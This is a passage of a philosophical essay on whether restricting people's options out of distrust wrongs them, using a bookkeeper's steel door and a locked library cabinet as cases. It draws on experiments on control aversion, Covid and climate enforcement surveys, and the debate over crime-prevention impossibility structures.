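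One could reply that he is free to swim across but that this freedom is worthless to him. Intropi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks that someone who values freedom as the absence of interference will be drawn to conclude that every unobstructed option has some value, even for people who cannot use it. An example he discusses in *The Symbolic Value of Freedom* makes this more plausible. A political party holds its conference in a theatre that members can enter only by scanning their fingerprints. The party deletes the fingerprints of members who are too disabled to attend. They could not have come anyway, but they would have good reason to take this as an affront to their status as citizens. In that paper Intropi explains the affront by what political liberties symbolise, so the example does not directly support his earlier argument, but it does show that taking away an option can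 matter even when the person could never have used it.

Intropi and Bader agree more than their dispute about murder suggests. Both think that only people can make someone unfree, and that a person can be free to do what she is unable to do. They agree on these points because both want a definition of freedom that fits a status view. They disagree about whether a person can be free to act wrongly, and whether someone can be made unfree without a violation of her rights.

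There may be several good reasons to value freedom, and they may support different definitions of it. For example, someone who valued freedom because it is good for people would have little reason to call the exhausted swimmer free. Intropi does not try to rule out this possibility. He thinks it is enough to show that a definition fits some of the reasons for valuing freedom, as long as those reasons belong to a coherent theory. He gives Steiner's account of justice as an example of such a theory.

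Steiner starts from the fact that we cannot avoid restricting one another's freedom. Two people cannot both build a house on the same spot, for example. He thinks justice is about how to arrange these restrictions, not about whose aims are better. He holds that everyone has a right to equal freedom, meaning that nobody should be more restricted than anyone else.

Intropi accepts that Steiner never relies on freedom being good for people, but argues that he implicitly relies on a status view, which is based on respect for people's agency. Steiner defends equal freedom by appealing to Kant's principle that we must not treat others merely as means. Pursuing any purpose requires freedom, so someone who leaves another person with less freedom than himself has very plausibly subordinated her purposes to his own. The reason against restricting her freedom in this way is decisive rather than merely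 pro tanto, because justice requires us not to upset the equal distribution.

Intropi also finds pro tanto reasons in Steiner, arguing that restrictions would not raise a problem of justice unless, before there were any rules, people had some reason not to restrict one another as well as some reason to act. This is less convincing, because two drivers who want the same parking space need a rule about who gets it even if neither had any reason to leave it to the other. The passage about Kant is better evidence that Steiner assumes a status view, but it supports only a right to an equal share of freedom.

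Such a right would not help Ana much. On Steiner's definition, the steel door makes her unfree to take the money, though a snowdrift would not have. But if the shop belongs to the owner as part of a just distribution, Steiner's decisive reason protects his control of the back room, not her access to it. Only a pro tanto reason of the kind that Intropi himself defends could count against the door.

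## Does restricting someone out of distrust wrong her? Objections and replies

Intropi's pro tanto reason is usually slight, so if Ana is right to resent the steel door, it is probably because the owner fitted it out of distrust. But distrust is often sensible. Some bookkeepers steal, and an owner who never allowed for this might soon go out of business.

### Distrust that turns out to be right

Suppose Ana had been planning to empty the safe that weekend, and the owner had overheard her discussing it on the phone. His distrust was then correct and based on good evidence. She has little ground to complain that he treated her as a thief, because people have no right to be thought better of than they deserve.

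Being right is not enough, however. Suppose the owner knew nothing of the plan and fitted the door because he thinks people with Ana's accent are dishonest. He is right about her only by luck, since he would have done the same to an honest woman with that accent, and clearly wronged her. Ana can make the same complaint about his reasoning, although her plan to steal makes it awkward for her to do so.

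Now suppose Ana is honest, but money has disappeared every time she worked late because the owner's nephew has been taking it. The owner's distrust is mistaken but reasonable. When he finds out about the nephew, he should apologise to her, but most of us would not blame him for fitting the door.

So the quality of the owner's evidence matters more than whether he is right. People can complain when others distrust them without good grounds. This complaint is narrower than one against all distrust, but it still covers Ana in the original case, because the owner had ten years of evidence that she was honest.

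Some recent work makes distrust look less like a judgment of other people. Bonicalzi (2026), in *Ethics and Practice*, summarises an article by Thomas Szanto, who thinks distrust serves to adjust how we are disposed to react to people in future and to prepare us for the harm we would suffer if they betrayed us. On this account, an owner whose last three bookkeepers robbed him may only be preparing himself for another betrayal. That makes his door easier to forgive, but it gives him no evidence about Ana, and he is protecting himself by treating her as if she were one of the three who robbed him.

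Szanto also describes a deep distrust that people may feel towards organisations that dehumanise them by ignoring or denying their human qualities. If a police force has treated someone this way for years, she does not wrong it by distrusting it. People and organisations can lose whatever claim they have against distrust through their own conduct.

### A lock for a thousand people

Often the person who imposes a restriction has good evidence about a group and almost none about its individual members. In an invented example, a library with 1,000 members keeps old coins in an unlocked cabinet that members are not allowed to open. Only five members would ever take a coin if they got the chance. The librarian knows this, but she doesn't know who the five are. She fits a lock, and now none of the 1,000 can open the cabinet. What complaint do the other 995 have?

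They cannot say that she thinks badly of them. She ought to think that any particular member has a 99.5% chance of leaving the coins alone. She fitted the lock because there are so many members. Suppose she had known only that each member, independently of the others, had a 0.5% chance of being a thief. With ten members, the chance of at least one thief would have been about 5%, and she might not have bothered with a lock. With 1,000 members, it would have been over 99%, but her opinion of each member would have been the same.

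Ana's complaint is stronger because she is the only bookkeeper. An owner who fits a door to stop her from taking the money is thinking about what she might do, rather than what someone among a thousand people might do.

The honest members could say that the librarian has stopped relying on them. That is true, but we can stop relying on people without distrusting them, as when we don't ask a busy colleague for help. The honest members are like the weekend drug users who lose a drug because other people are addicted to it, except that the drug users lose something they enjoyed, while the members lose only the ability to do something they had no permission to do.

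Perhaps the lock expresses distrust regardless of what the librarian thinks. Jonker (2025), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, examines arguments that object to a practice because of what it means, especially the argument that selling certain things would be wrong because of what it expresses. He argues that these arguments face a dilemma, which he introduces with Paul Grice's distinction between two uses of "meaning". Spots mean measles because they are a symptom of it, while three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full because the conductor uses them to tell people so.

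Neither use helps the honest members much. The lock is poor evidence that the librarian distrusts any one of them, since she would have fitted it even if she had thought very highly of that member. She is also not using it to tell anyone anything.

Jonker also considers a third use, which concerns what actions do when performed. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise rather than just reporting one. Jonker sees potential in understanding expressive arguments in ethics this way, although he denies that it rescues the ones against markets. It fits some restrictions well. If the librarian had given every member a key to the cabinet and then demanded the keys back, she would have withdrawn her trust by doing so, whatever she felt about the members. But in fact she never gave them permission to open the cabinet, so it is less clear that she had entrusted the coins to them.

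A rule can also insult some of the people it covers even when it applies to everyone. Most airline passengers do not take offence at a scanner that everyone has to walk through, but a man whom the guards pull out of the queue on every trip has reason to. Suppose the librarian fitted her lock in the week that residents of a nearby hostel began to join. The rule would apply to all 1,000 members, but everyone would know that she had the hostel residents in mind.

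Without some history of this kind, a rule that singles nobody out need not express distrust of anybody. The 995 can still object that their refusal to steal no longer affects whether the coins are there in the morning. This is Intropi's other reason against removing options, but it is a slight one here. Economists have run experiments on a separate question, whether people feel distrusted when others control them.

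### If everyone is honest, and if some people are not

Intropi defended the reason to leave people able to act wrongly by assuming that everyone complies with morality, which seems to create a dilemma. If all 1,000 members are honest, the librarian has no cause to lock the cabinet, so it hardly matters whether she also has a reason not to. If five of them are dishonest, she has no reason to trust those five. In either case, trust seems never to count against a lock that anyone would want to fit.

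The first half of the dilemma overlooks the possibility that everyone acts rightly but some people are unsure of others. A nervous librarian could lock a cabinet in a town where nobody had ever stolen anything. One might object that if locking it were wrong, she would not do it in a town where everyone complied with morality. But Intropi claims only a pro tanto reason against the lock, and the librarian can act against such a reason without violating any duty. So even there, the reason could count against precautions that nobody needs.

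As for the second half, the dishonesty of five members does not cancel whatever reasons the librarian has to consider the other 995. She can take the honest members into account without knowing who they are, because she knows how many there are. Let *w* be the weight of the reason not to lock out one honest member, and *c* the weight of the reason to prevent one theft. If each of the five would steal once and the reasons simply add up, she should fit the lock when 5*c* is greater than 995*w*, which means when locking out an honest member matters less than 1/199 as much as a theft.

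That may ask too much, since the honest members lose so little. Some philosophers also deny that many trivial complaints can together outweigh one serious one. If they are right and a theft is serious enough, the lock would be justified however many honest members there were.

So the dilemma shows that where some people steal, the reason to leave people able to act wrongly will often be outweighed, but not that there is no such reason. The calculation is of little use in Ana's case, where the owner has to consider only one person and the main issue is how likely she is to steal, given his evidence.

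### Is anyone owed trust?

A woman who moves to a village cannot demand that her new neighbours leave their spare keys with her, even if she is honest. People give this sort of trust when they are ready to. If the argument from trust implied that everyone owes such trust to everyone else, that would be a good reason to reject the argument.

Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, describes a more modest kind of trust. Someone has civic trust in people if she is willing and unafraid to deal with them even though they could harm her, and if she relies on their concern or respect for her, rather than on "secrecy, force, or constant vigilance", to keep them from using what they know against her. Subway passengers need something like this to sit among strangers without worrying that someone will rob them or push them onto the tracks. The owner used to trust Ana in this way, but now relies on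 the steel door instead where the safe is concerned.

But Preston-Roedder's paper is mainly about deserving civic trust. He thinks morality requires us to live in a kind of harmony with other people, which we can do only if we are worthy of their civic trust. He uses this to explain why we should observe *constraints*, which are principles we should not violate even to prevent more violations of the same kind. For example, a man who stole wallets to pay for famine relief might do much good, but it would be foolish to trust him around a wallet.

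This implies that the owner should be trustworthy, not that he should trust Ana. Preston-Roedder argues elsewhere that living in harmony with people also involves being disposed to trust them in certain ways, which is closer to what Ana needs. But he thinks being unafraid of people is appropriate only if dealing with them does not raise one's total risk of loss. Leaving the coins open to 1,000 people does raise the librarian's risk, so she can lock the cabinet without withholding appropriate trust.

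The librarian probably remains worthy of the members' trust too. Preston-Roedder compares a thief with police officers who would risk injuring a bystander to chase a violent criminal by car. He thinks the officers are no less worthy of civic trust for this if they take the risk only when it is proportionate to the good they expect to do. The honest members are in something like the bystanders' position, but they have much less to lose.

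A better reply is that Ana does not need to show that the owner owed her trust. Trust and distrust are contraries, so he could have done neither. For example, an owner who fits a steel door before he has hired anyone neither trusts nor distrusts his future bookkeeper. Ana needs to claim only that other people should not treat her as untrustworthy without good grounds, which is much easier to defend. Similarly, a judge must treat a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, but she does not have to trust him.

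This reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to show that freedom is valuable. Kramer described the freedom to harm oneself as typically a hallmark of respect. But if all that others owe us is an absence of unfounded distrust, people who leave us alone out of indifference give us everything we are owed as far as trust is concerned, and the freedom they leave us with is not a mark of respect or of anything else. The argument from trust can therefore explain what is wrong with taking certain options away without showing that having them was valuable.

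People can even leave someone alone because they distrust her. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to lecture on misinformation about vaccines. The waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has had the science falsified. David is worried about the child and has the evidence ready, but he decides that Rebecca cannot weigh it properly, so he says nothing.

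Galley thinks David treats Rebecca paternalistically even though he has not removed any of her options, because he distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons, avoids trying to persuade her as a result, and assumes that his own judgement of her competence is superior. Galley concludes that we have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something defeats it) not to let this kind of distrust stop us from trying to persuade people. When someone holds a view we think is badly mistaken, we should attribute it to an error in her reasoning, not to an inability to reason. This obligation does not require us to argue with every stranger about vaccines. If David had kept quiet because he was late for his lecture, none of Galley's conditions would have applied.

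If Galley is right, distrust can wrong people who keep every option they had. His view also suggests that, before calling the locksmith, the owner could have told Ana he was worried about the safe and asked her what she thought they should do. That would have treated her as someone who can respond to reasons, and he might still have fitted a door afterwards.

### The restricter's motive and the loss of freedom

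Galley thinks the motive behind David's silence is what wrongs Rebecca. If the owner's motive is likewise what wrongs Ana, it is not obvious that her complaint is about freedom. A door that the insurers demanded would have removed the same option without offending her. If the owner had fitted no door but told everyone at the staff party that she was a thief, she would have been offended without losing any option. The insult seems to explain her resentment in every case.

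One way to connect loss of freedom with disrespect is to say that an obstacle makes people unfree only if somebody intended it. *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator* (Hindriks 2016) credits Isaiah Berlin with the point that intentional restrictions show ill will and are therefore disrespectful. For example, a dictator who walls off a valley to stop the villagers from leaving both takes away their freedom and shows contempt for them.

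But suppose another dictator builds the same wall to keep the wind off his orchard, and does not care whether anyone lives in the valley. Hindriks argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. He therefore thinks we should count a constraint as reducing freedom if some agent can be held morally responsible for it, whether or not anyone imposed it intentionally. He argues that this criterion best captures how freedom relates to respect.

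Berlin also observed that it would be odd if people could make themselves freer by changing what they want. The villagers, for example, could then free themselves by losing interest in the outside world. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued that this favours defining freedom in terms of intentions, but Hindriks rejects their argument. Berlin's observation still supports Ana's case, since it suggests that the steel door can make her less free even though she never wanted to go in.

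Defenders of a status view can use Hindriks's point about indifference to identify a second kind of disrespect, besides distrust. Mildred did not distrust Noah when she fenced off the quicksand, but if she did not care whether anyone else had a use for the place, she resembles the dictator with the orchard. An owner shows neither kind of disrespect, however, when he tells Ana that his insurers insist on a door and that he is sorry about it.

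So the motive does matter, but that does not make the loss of the option irrelevant. An owner who suspects Ana but leaves the room unlocked still lets her decide whether to be honest. When he fits the door, he acts on his suspicion by taking that decision away from her. Similarly, breaking a promise out of spite is worse than breaking it through forgetfulness, but we could not explain what the spiteful person did wrong without mentioning the promise. On this view, there is a reason not to remove an option out of unfounded distrust, whatever the option is. Intropi wants a broader conclusion that also covers restrictions with other motives.

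John Lawless (2018), in *Gruesome Freedom*, doubts that we should try to combine the two concerns. He argues that people who think of freedom as non-interference care about both a wide range of options and other people's respect, and that their definition captures neither concern well. A landslide can be as bad for our options as a locked door. Lawless also thinks that focusing on interference directs us to things that are at best irrelevant to gaining respect and at worst hostile to it. David's silence in the diner could be an example, since he disrespects Rebecca precisely by leaving her alone. Lawless would prefer a conception of freedom that focuses directly on what he calls "the social conditions of respect".

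This seems right about Ana, because we would learn almost nothing about why she minds the door by counting her options. Someone who accepts the argument from trust can agree, while claiming only that restricting people is one way among others of disrespecting them. Lawless's argument is more of a problem for Intropi's definition of freedom as the absence of human interference, because that definition has less support if interference is a poor guide to respect.

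Intropi has since described another way options and respect can be connected. According to *The Symbolic Value of Freedom*, a freedom has symbolic value when having it represents something else of value, such as equality or the dignity of citizens. Nelson Mandela's release from prison in 1990 mattered to many people who gained no options that day. Intropi explains its symbolism as prefiguration, which we might understand as pointing ahead to a country where others would also be free.

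He explains the symbolism of political liberties differently, comparing it to synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as when a captain calls sailors "hands". Being able to enter a party conference is a small part of a person's standing as a citizen, but it can come to represent the whole. That is why the disabled members whose fingerprints the party deleted could feel they had lost much more than entry to a theatre.

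The unlocked room may have come to represent the confidence between Ana and the owner in the same way. In that case, locking it could matter a good deal even though the option was worth little to her. But if the owner never thought of the room that way, they could sincerely disagree about whether he had ended anything. Also, only some freedoms represent anything. As far as we know, nobody saw access to the quicksand as a symbol of Noah's standing. Symbolic value can therefore explain why some restrictions hurt so much, but not why there should be a reason against all of them.

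### What an honest person can show

Restrictions can also affect what a restricted person can express. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026), in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, start from Scanlon's idea that many actions have a meaning that comes from the agent's reasons for doing them. Suppose a man visits his aunt in hospital every Sunday because he is fond of her, and then his uncle starts paying him fifty pounds a visit. He may still go out of fondness, but his visits no longer show it as clearly. Although the uncle meant well and gave him an extra reason to do something good, the nephew has reason to wish his uncle had not offered the money.

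Chipp-Miller and Davia argue that we have a moral interest in keeping opportunities to express ourselves through our actions. These opportunities help give us control over our deliberation, because part of that control is being able to shape a meaningful life through what we express. They conclude that it is sometimes wrong to give people new reasons to do what they were going to do anyway.

A notice promising to prosecute thieves would have given Ana a new reason of this kind. The steel door goes further by making her reasons irrelevant. This helps explain why she should mind the door more than a new set of shelves, which the argument from refusal could not do. She could express her honesty by leaving the money alone, but she never expressed anything by not standing where the shelves now are. She can lose this opportunity even when the owner means well, so she has a complaint about the door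 that does not depend on his motive.

But losing the opportunity to express her honesty gives Ana a complaint only if she had something to express. She never thought about the safe, and it is hard to see how someone could express honesty by not doing what has never occurred to her. It would be different if she were deep in debt, everyone in the shop knew it, and the money was still there every morning. A door that the insurers demanded would deprive her of the same opportunity, so Chipp-Miller and Davia's point cannot explain why she should mind the owner's distrust in particular.

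### Does the reason depend on something good?

Chipp-Miller and Davia appeal to people's interest in expressing themselves, which is easy to see as an appeal to what is good for people. Intropi's view also appears to depend on a good, because he derives the reason not to interfere from the impersonal good of agents having opportunities. If so, his status view looks like a good-based view after all.

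Intropi answers a similar charge in a footnote about versions of the status view on which people have a full right to freedom. A reviewer asked whether the value lies in having the right or in others not infringing it. If it lay in having the right, a racial minority's rights would have value even if they existed only on paper, with the majority violating them and the authorities doing nothing. Intropi thinks the value lies in others not infringing the right. But that makes the value of freedom sound like just another good, the good of not suffering interference. He replies that non-interference is good only because there is already a reason not to interfere, and that leaving people alone is how we act on this reason.

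This is a reasonable answer to the reviewer. It is good when people keep their promises, but that need not be why they ought to keep them. It may be good because they ought to. But the answer does not help if the reason not to interfere itself comes from the goodness of opportunities. In that case, it is good that agents have opportunities, so we have a reason not to interfere with them, and so it is good when we do not. The explanation still begins with a good, though it is not circular, because the two goods are different.

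Suppose the local locksmith has one steel door left. If the owner does not buy it, the baker next door will install it to keep out her own bookkeeper, who is just as honest as Ana. One honest bookkeeper loses one option either way, so the value of opportunities gives the owner no reason to refrain from buying the door, but a status view does.

Intropi needs what Preston-Roedder calls an agent-relative reason, which gives each person her own aim, such as not coercing anyone herself. But the goodness of opportunities seems to support only an agent-neutral reason, which gives everyone the same aim.

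Preston-Roedder's own account suggests that an agent-relative reason could come from what makes someone worthy of trust, rather than from how many opportunities people have. If the owner were willing to coerce Ana whenever this would reduce the total amount of coercion, she would have to be on her guard with him, however good his intentions. But the constraints Preston-Roedder defends are against mistreating people, for example by stealing from them or coercing them. Ana need not fear a man merely because he puts a door on his own back room, so trustworthiness cannot be the basis of a reason that counts against removing every kind of option.

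It is easier to see why a reason not to restrict people out of unfounded distrust would be agent-relative, because it concerns how one person regards and treats another. The owner could not excuse himself to Ana by explaining that if he had not fitted the door to keep her out, the baker would have insulted someone else.

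## 2006 onwards: experiments on whether people take control as distrust

The owner told Ana why he fitted the steel door, so she did not have to guess what he thought of her. Many people who restrict others give no reason, so those they restrict have to guess. If hardly anyone took a restriction as a sign of distrust, few people would have the complaint that the argument from trust describes. Economists have run experiments that bear on this, mainly to find out whether employers lose by controlling their staff.

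### A game with a minimum transfer

The best-known of these experiments is a game for two strangers, which Falk and Kosfeld described in *Distrust* (2004) and published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to send to the principal, and the experimenters double what she sends. If she sends 20, she keeps 100 and the principal gets 40. Points are worth money, so an agent who cared only about her own earnings would send nothing.

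Before the agent decides how many points to send, the principal chooses whether to leave her free or require a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld set this minimum at 5 points for some pairs, 10 for others and 20 for the rest. A principal who expects a selfish agent should always impose the minimum, since even 5 points are better than none, but most principals left the agent free.

Principals who left agents free received more on average when the minimum was low. With a minimum of 5, agents sent about 25 points if the principal left them free and about 12 if he did not. With a minimum of 10, they sent about 23 and about 17. With a minimum of 20, the principal's choice made little difference to the average. These averages combine two opposite effects. The minimum forced selfish agents to send more, but many of the others sent less than they would have sent freely, which Falk and Kosfeld called the hidden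 cost of control.

The 5-point minimum resembles Ana's door. An agent who was going to send 25 points lost only the options of sending fewer than 5, which she did not want. If she cared only about the options she meant to use, she would still have sent 25.

When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they saw the principal's decision, most of those who had reacted badly to control said they took it as a signal of distrust and as a limit on their autonomy. The argument from trust would lead us to expect the first answer. But an agent could give the second because she dislikes having her choices limited, whatever the reason. The principal showed distrust and limited the agent's choices in a single act, so we cannot tell from the size of the agent's transfer which she minded more.

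The same numbers could also reflect gratitude instead of resentment, with agents sending more to reward principals who left them free. This matters for the disagreement about whether leaving people alone is a mark of respect, as Kramer thinks, or only the absence of an insult. If agents were rewarding trust, they saw it as more than they could have expected from a stranger.

Agents who felt distrusted were probably right. No insurer requires a minimum in this game, and a principal has little reason to impose one unless he thinks the agent might send less. But unlike Ana's employer, he knows only that the agent is playing a game for money, and some people in that position keep everything. So an agent can be right that the principal distrusts her and still have little ground for saying that he wronged her.

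The game also differs from Ana's case in that the agent is allowed to keep all her points, though doing so would be rather mean, while Ana had no permission to take the money. People might resent losing options they were entitled to use much more than losing the option to steal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about restrictions on permissible choices than about Intropi's claim that we have some reason to leave people able to act wrongly.

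### Repeating the experiment

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with the two lower minimums, using 476 participants from demographically different student pools. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs. But these costs were usually too small to undermine the benefit of forcing selfish agents to send something, so, unlike in the original experiment, principals did not generally lose by imposing a minimum. FORRT's atlas of replication studies, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, classes this outcome as mixed.

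Falk and Kosfeld had also given people a questionnaire that described imaginary situations at work and asked how motivated they would be in each. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the same questionnaire and got similar results, even though their participants had reacted less strongly to control than Falk and Kosfeld's in the game played for money.

To find out why, the three economists ran the game with 228 more people and paid everyone a flat fee, so points had no cash value. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. One possible explanation is that agents who are left alone send a lot when points are worth nothing, so they can cut back more when a principal's control annoys them. With real money at stake, many send little even when left alone.

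An employer deciding whether to monitor his staff should care about this difference, because it suggests that what people say about control is a poor guide to how much monitoring will cost him. The difference matters less to the argument from trust, since someone can feel insulted and still work exactly as before because she needs the wages. But it is a reason to be cautious about surveys, which can record only what people think they would do or feel.

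### Rules that are voluntary or enforced

Economists now use the term control aversion for the tendency to be less willing to do something when someone else enforces it. Schmelz (2020) looked for it among 4,799 people in Germany during the first months of the pandemic, in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed to wear masks, get vaccinated, limit their contacts, limit their travel and use a contact-tracing app. They rated each measure twice, once as if the government strongly recommended it and once as if the government enforced it.

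The difference was largest for the app. If it was voluntary, 36% fully agreed to use it and 22% did not agree at all, but if the government made it compulsory and checked, 18% fully agreed and 41% did not agree at all. Enforcement also lowered average agreement to vaccination and to limiting contacts, but made no significant difference to the average for masks or travel.

Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% of people were control-averse, and 12% to 28% agreed more if the measure was enforced. About half gave the same answer both times. Only 7% were control-averse about all five measures, so people do not generally take enforcement badly. Those who did not mind may have thought the rules were meant for somebody else, as an honest library member might think about a locked cabinet.

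Schmelz suggests that enforcement may signal that the government does not trust people to be responsible. This would help to explain her odd finding that people who thought most others could be trusted were *more* control-averse. If they believed their neighbours would behave well without being forced, they might take a mandate as an insult to everyone. When Saxony-Anhalt replaced its contact restrictions with a recommendation, its prime minister likewise called the change "a sign of our trust in the population".

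But people who trust their neighbours may simply think a mandate unnecessary, and a pointless rule can irritate people without insulting them. Other explanations Schmelz mentions are that enforcement may stop people from thinking of the matter as a moral one, or make them feel less autonomous. Some of those who objected to the compulsory app may not have cared what the government thought of them, and may just not have wanted it checking their phones.

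People who distrusted the government more were also more control-averse on all five measures. This fits the argument against paternalism from citizens' trust in their government, but it does not show that these people felt distrusted. The associations were modest. For contacts, travel and masks, people who were one standard deviation higher in distrust of the government were 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations higher in control aversion.

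Schmelz points out that within six weeks of the app's launch, downloads equalled about 37% of the phones that could run it, almost exactly the share of respondents who had fully agreed to use it. This is some reason to trust the answers about voluntary measures, but it cannot confirm the answers about a compulsory app, because Germany launched the app as voluntary. Schmelz also asked whether people agreed to do what the rule required, not whether they would obey it, so many of those who objected might have complied.

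Governments can also lose trust by leaving people free. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (2022) acknowledges that mandates may undermine trust in government, especially if the government had promised not to impose them, but adds that keeping the trust of people who are already vaccinated may require firmer measures. Someone who got vaccinated and stayed at home for months may feel let down if the government does nothing about those who refuse.

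### Climate rules and the feeling of losing freedom

In April 2022, Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans similar questions about changes in how they lived, such as eating less meat and not driving in city centres (*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, 2026). For example, 43% fully agreed to heat their living rooms to no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, compared with 15% if it was enforced. On average, enforcement reduced agreement with the five climate policies about one and a half times as much as it did with the five Covid measures.

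People who described themselves as more altruistic were more willing to make these changes voluntarily, and also more control-averse. A defender of the argument from trust would predict roughly this, since Ana has more to complain about if she was never going to steal. But the link may be partly arithmetic, because someone who chooses 4 for the voluntary version can drop by four points, while someone who chooses 0 can't drop at all.

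For all five climate policies, the best predictor of control aversion was whether people thought enforcement would restrict their freedom. Schmelz and Bowles do not claim that this belief caused the aversion. A man who loves driving may say that a car ban restricts his freedom because he already dislikes the ban. Schmelz and Bowles also asked about freedom, not distrust, so their results fit a simple dislike of losing options at least as well as they fit the argument from trust.

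No more than half of respondents felt that enforcing any one of the ten policies would restrict their freedom. Among the climate policies, the proportion ranged from 25% for a ban on short-haul flights to 48% for limits on meat. On Carter's or Kramer's definition, an effective ban on short-haul flights would make almost everyone less free, including people who never fly. Most respondents seem to have had something narrower in mind, perhaps only the loss of options they cared about. This suggests that many people would not describe what happened to Ana as a loss of freedom, even if they thought the owner had insulted her. It does not refute the non-moralised definition, which philosophers adopted because it was useful, not because it matched ordinary speech.

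Schmelz and Bowles also tried to reduce control aversion by changing how they presented the policies. In one version they said that enforcement stops free riders from taking advantage of people who do their share, and in another they described limiting one's carbon footprint as a shared moral duty. Neither made any real difference. If people disliked enforcement mainly because they felt accused, one might expect them to object less when told that the rule was aimed at free riders. This is only weak evidence against distrust as the main explanation, because a few words in a questionnaire may not change how anyone sees a ban.

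People may also dislike enforcement because it implies that they are subordinates. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (2021) suggests that enforcing a rule signals a hierarchical relationship, while a moral recommendation treats people as members of a community. Someone could resent taking orders even from a government that trusted her completely. Her resentment would be closer to Pettit's worry about being under another's power than to Kramer's worry about distrust.

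### Feeling distrusted and being wronged

These studies show that some people respond badly to control, and Falk and Kosfeld's agents often said distrust was one of the reasons. How much this supports the argument from trust depends on what makes a restriction insulting. On Cornell's view, an act expresses what the people affected can reasonably take it to mean, so evidence of how they actually take it is directly relevant, although their interpretation may be unreasonable. If the insult lies in the restricter's reason for acting, as it mainly does in the argument from trust, we need to know what that reason was, and the other person's reaction is at best a clue to it.

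People's feelings can mislead us about whether a restriction wrongs them. Suppose a clinic blocks all new employees from patients' records until they have finished their training. A new receptionist who doesn't know this finds on her first morning that she can't open the records. She feels accused of something and goes home upset, but nobody has wronged her. Now suppose a new manager removes the access of a colleague who finished his training years ago, because the manager thinks that people from his part of town sell information. The manager blames a software fault. The colleague has been wronged, but he feels only inconvenienced and asks someone else to look things up for him.

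People can also get used to being controlled. Schmelz found that respondents who had grown up in East Germany were less control-averse than West Germans about every measure except masks, and that the difference was larger among those who were already adults when the Berlin Wall fell. She attributes this to their having lived with surveillance, compulsory vaccination and limits on travel. That they got used to control is no reason to think the East German state wronged them less. If a restriction were wrong only to the extent that people resented it, a government could make its restrictions less wrong by keeping them in place for a generation.

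The same point applies to people who like being controlled. If every agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game had sent more when the principal imposed a minimum, principals would have had a good financial reason to impose one, but that would not have settled whether doing so was a decent way to treat someone they had good reason to trust. Conversely, an employer who stops monitoring his staff only because he has read that they work harder unwatched may not trust them any more than he did before.

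Evidence about how people react to restrictions does give those who impose them innocently a reason to explain why. If an owner fits a steel door because his insurers insist on it, and he knows that people often take such measures as distrust, it would be unkind not to show his bookkeeper the insurers' letter.

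## Making wrongdoing impossible: crime prevention, moral enhancement and whom the argument protects

The owner's steel door affects one bookkeeper. A government can do something similar to a whole population by requiring cars, websites or buildings to be designed to make certain crimes physically impossible. Everyone then loses the option to commit those crimes, including the many people who were never going to. Some philosophers have gone further and asked whether we should alter people's minds so that they cannot carry out serious wrongs.

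### Crimes that nobody can commit

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013) calls such measures impossibility structures. He defines one as government action that aims to make a kind of criminal conduct effectively impossible for everyone, without any finding that particular people are likely to offend. A device that sensed a red light and applied the car's brakes would be an impossibility structure. A camera that catches every driver who runs the light is not, because drivers can still run it and pay the fine. Ana's door is not one either, because a private person fitted it.

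Ordinary criminal law gives people reasons not to offend and leaves the decision to them. In Rich's terms, under such a law they "shouldn't" offend, whereas under an impossibility structure they "can't". A burglar who stays at home for fear of prison still chooses to obey the law, unlike a driver whose car brakes by itself.

Rich lists several benefits of impossibility structures besides preventing harm, and one concerns distrust. Police officers who look for offenders have to suspect someone, and they inevitably stop some innocent people. Prejudice can also affect whom they stop. A measure that applies to everybody avoids both problems. A young man whom the police breathalyse every Saturday because of the street he lives on might feel less distrusted if every car in town had an alcohol sensor. So people who object to unfounded distrust have a reason to support some impossibility structures.

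The drawbacks Rich considers include preventing harmless conduct that resembles the crime, preventing people from breaking the law for a good reason, and stifling discussion of whether the law is good. If nobody can break a foolish law, there will be no sympathetic defendants whose cases show that it is foolish.

Rich accepts that there is no legal right to commit crimes. He also notices that many people want murder prevented by almost any means but feel that speeding drivers should have a "sporting chance". Some places have banned speed traps or red-light cameras. The feeling that speeders should have a chance has little to do with trust, because a driver who wants to get away with speeding is not asking anyone to rely on him to keep to the limit.

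According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich thinks perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, which courts can punish without proving what the offender intended or knew. For most other crimes, he thinks it "threatens our right to be free in our thoughts". For example, if two people each take someone else's umbrella from a restaurant stand, one to steal it and the other by mistake, a device that stopped only the thief would have to detect or change what they were thinking. Drink-driving is usually a strict-liability offence in the United States, and a car can measure alcohol without detecting anyone's plans, so Rich's test seems to permit a device that prevents it.

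The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the general trend technological management. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) and earlier work, he contrasts rules, which tell people what they ought to do, with designs that let them do only what the regulator wants. He worries mainly about moral community, in which he thinks people try to do the right thing for the right reason. They have less opportunity to do so, in his view, if they can do nothing else. He does not reject all technological management, and he is concerned with its cumulative effect as well as individual measures. Rich raises a similar worry in *When preventing crime stunts moral growth* about making people unable to choose to break the law.

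Brownsword's worry applies even when there is no distrust. If a council bought trams that cannot exceed the speed limit only because they were cheaper, its drivers would still have one fewer chance to act responsibly.

### Where the American drink-driving rule stands

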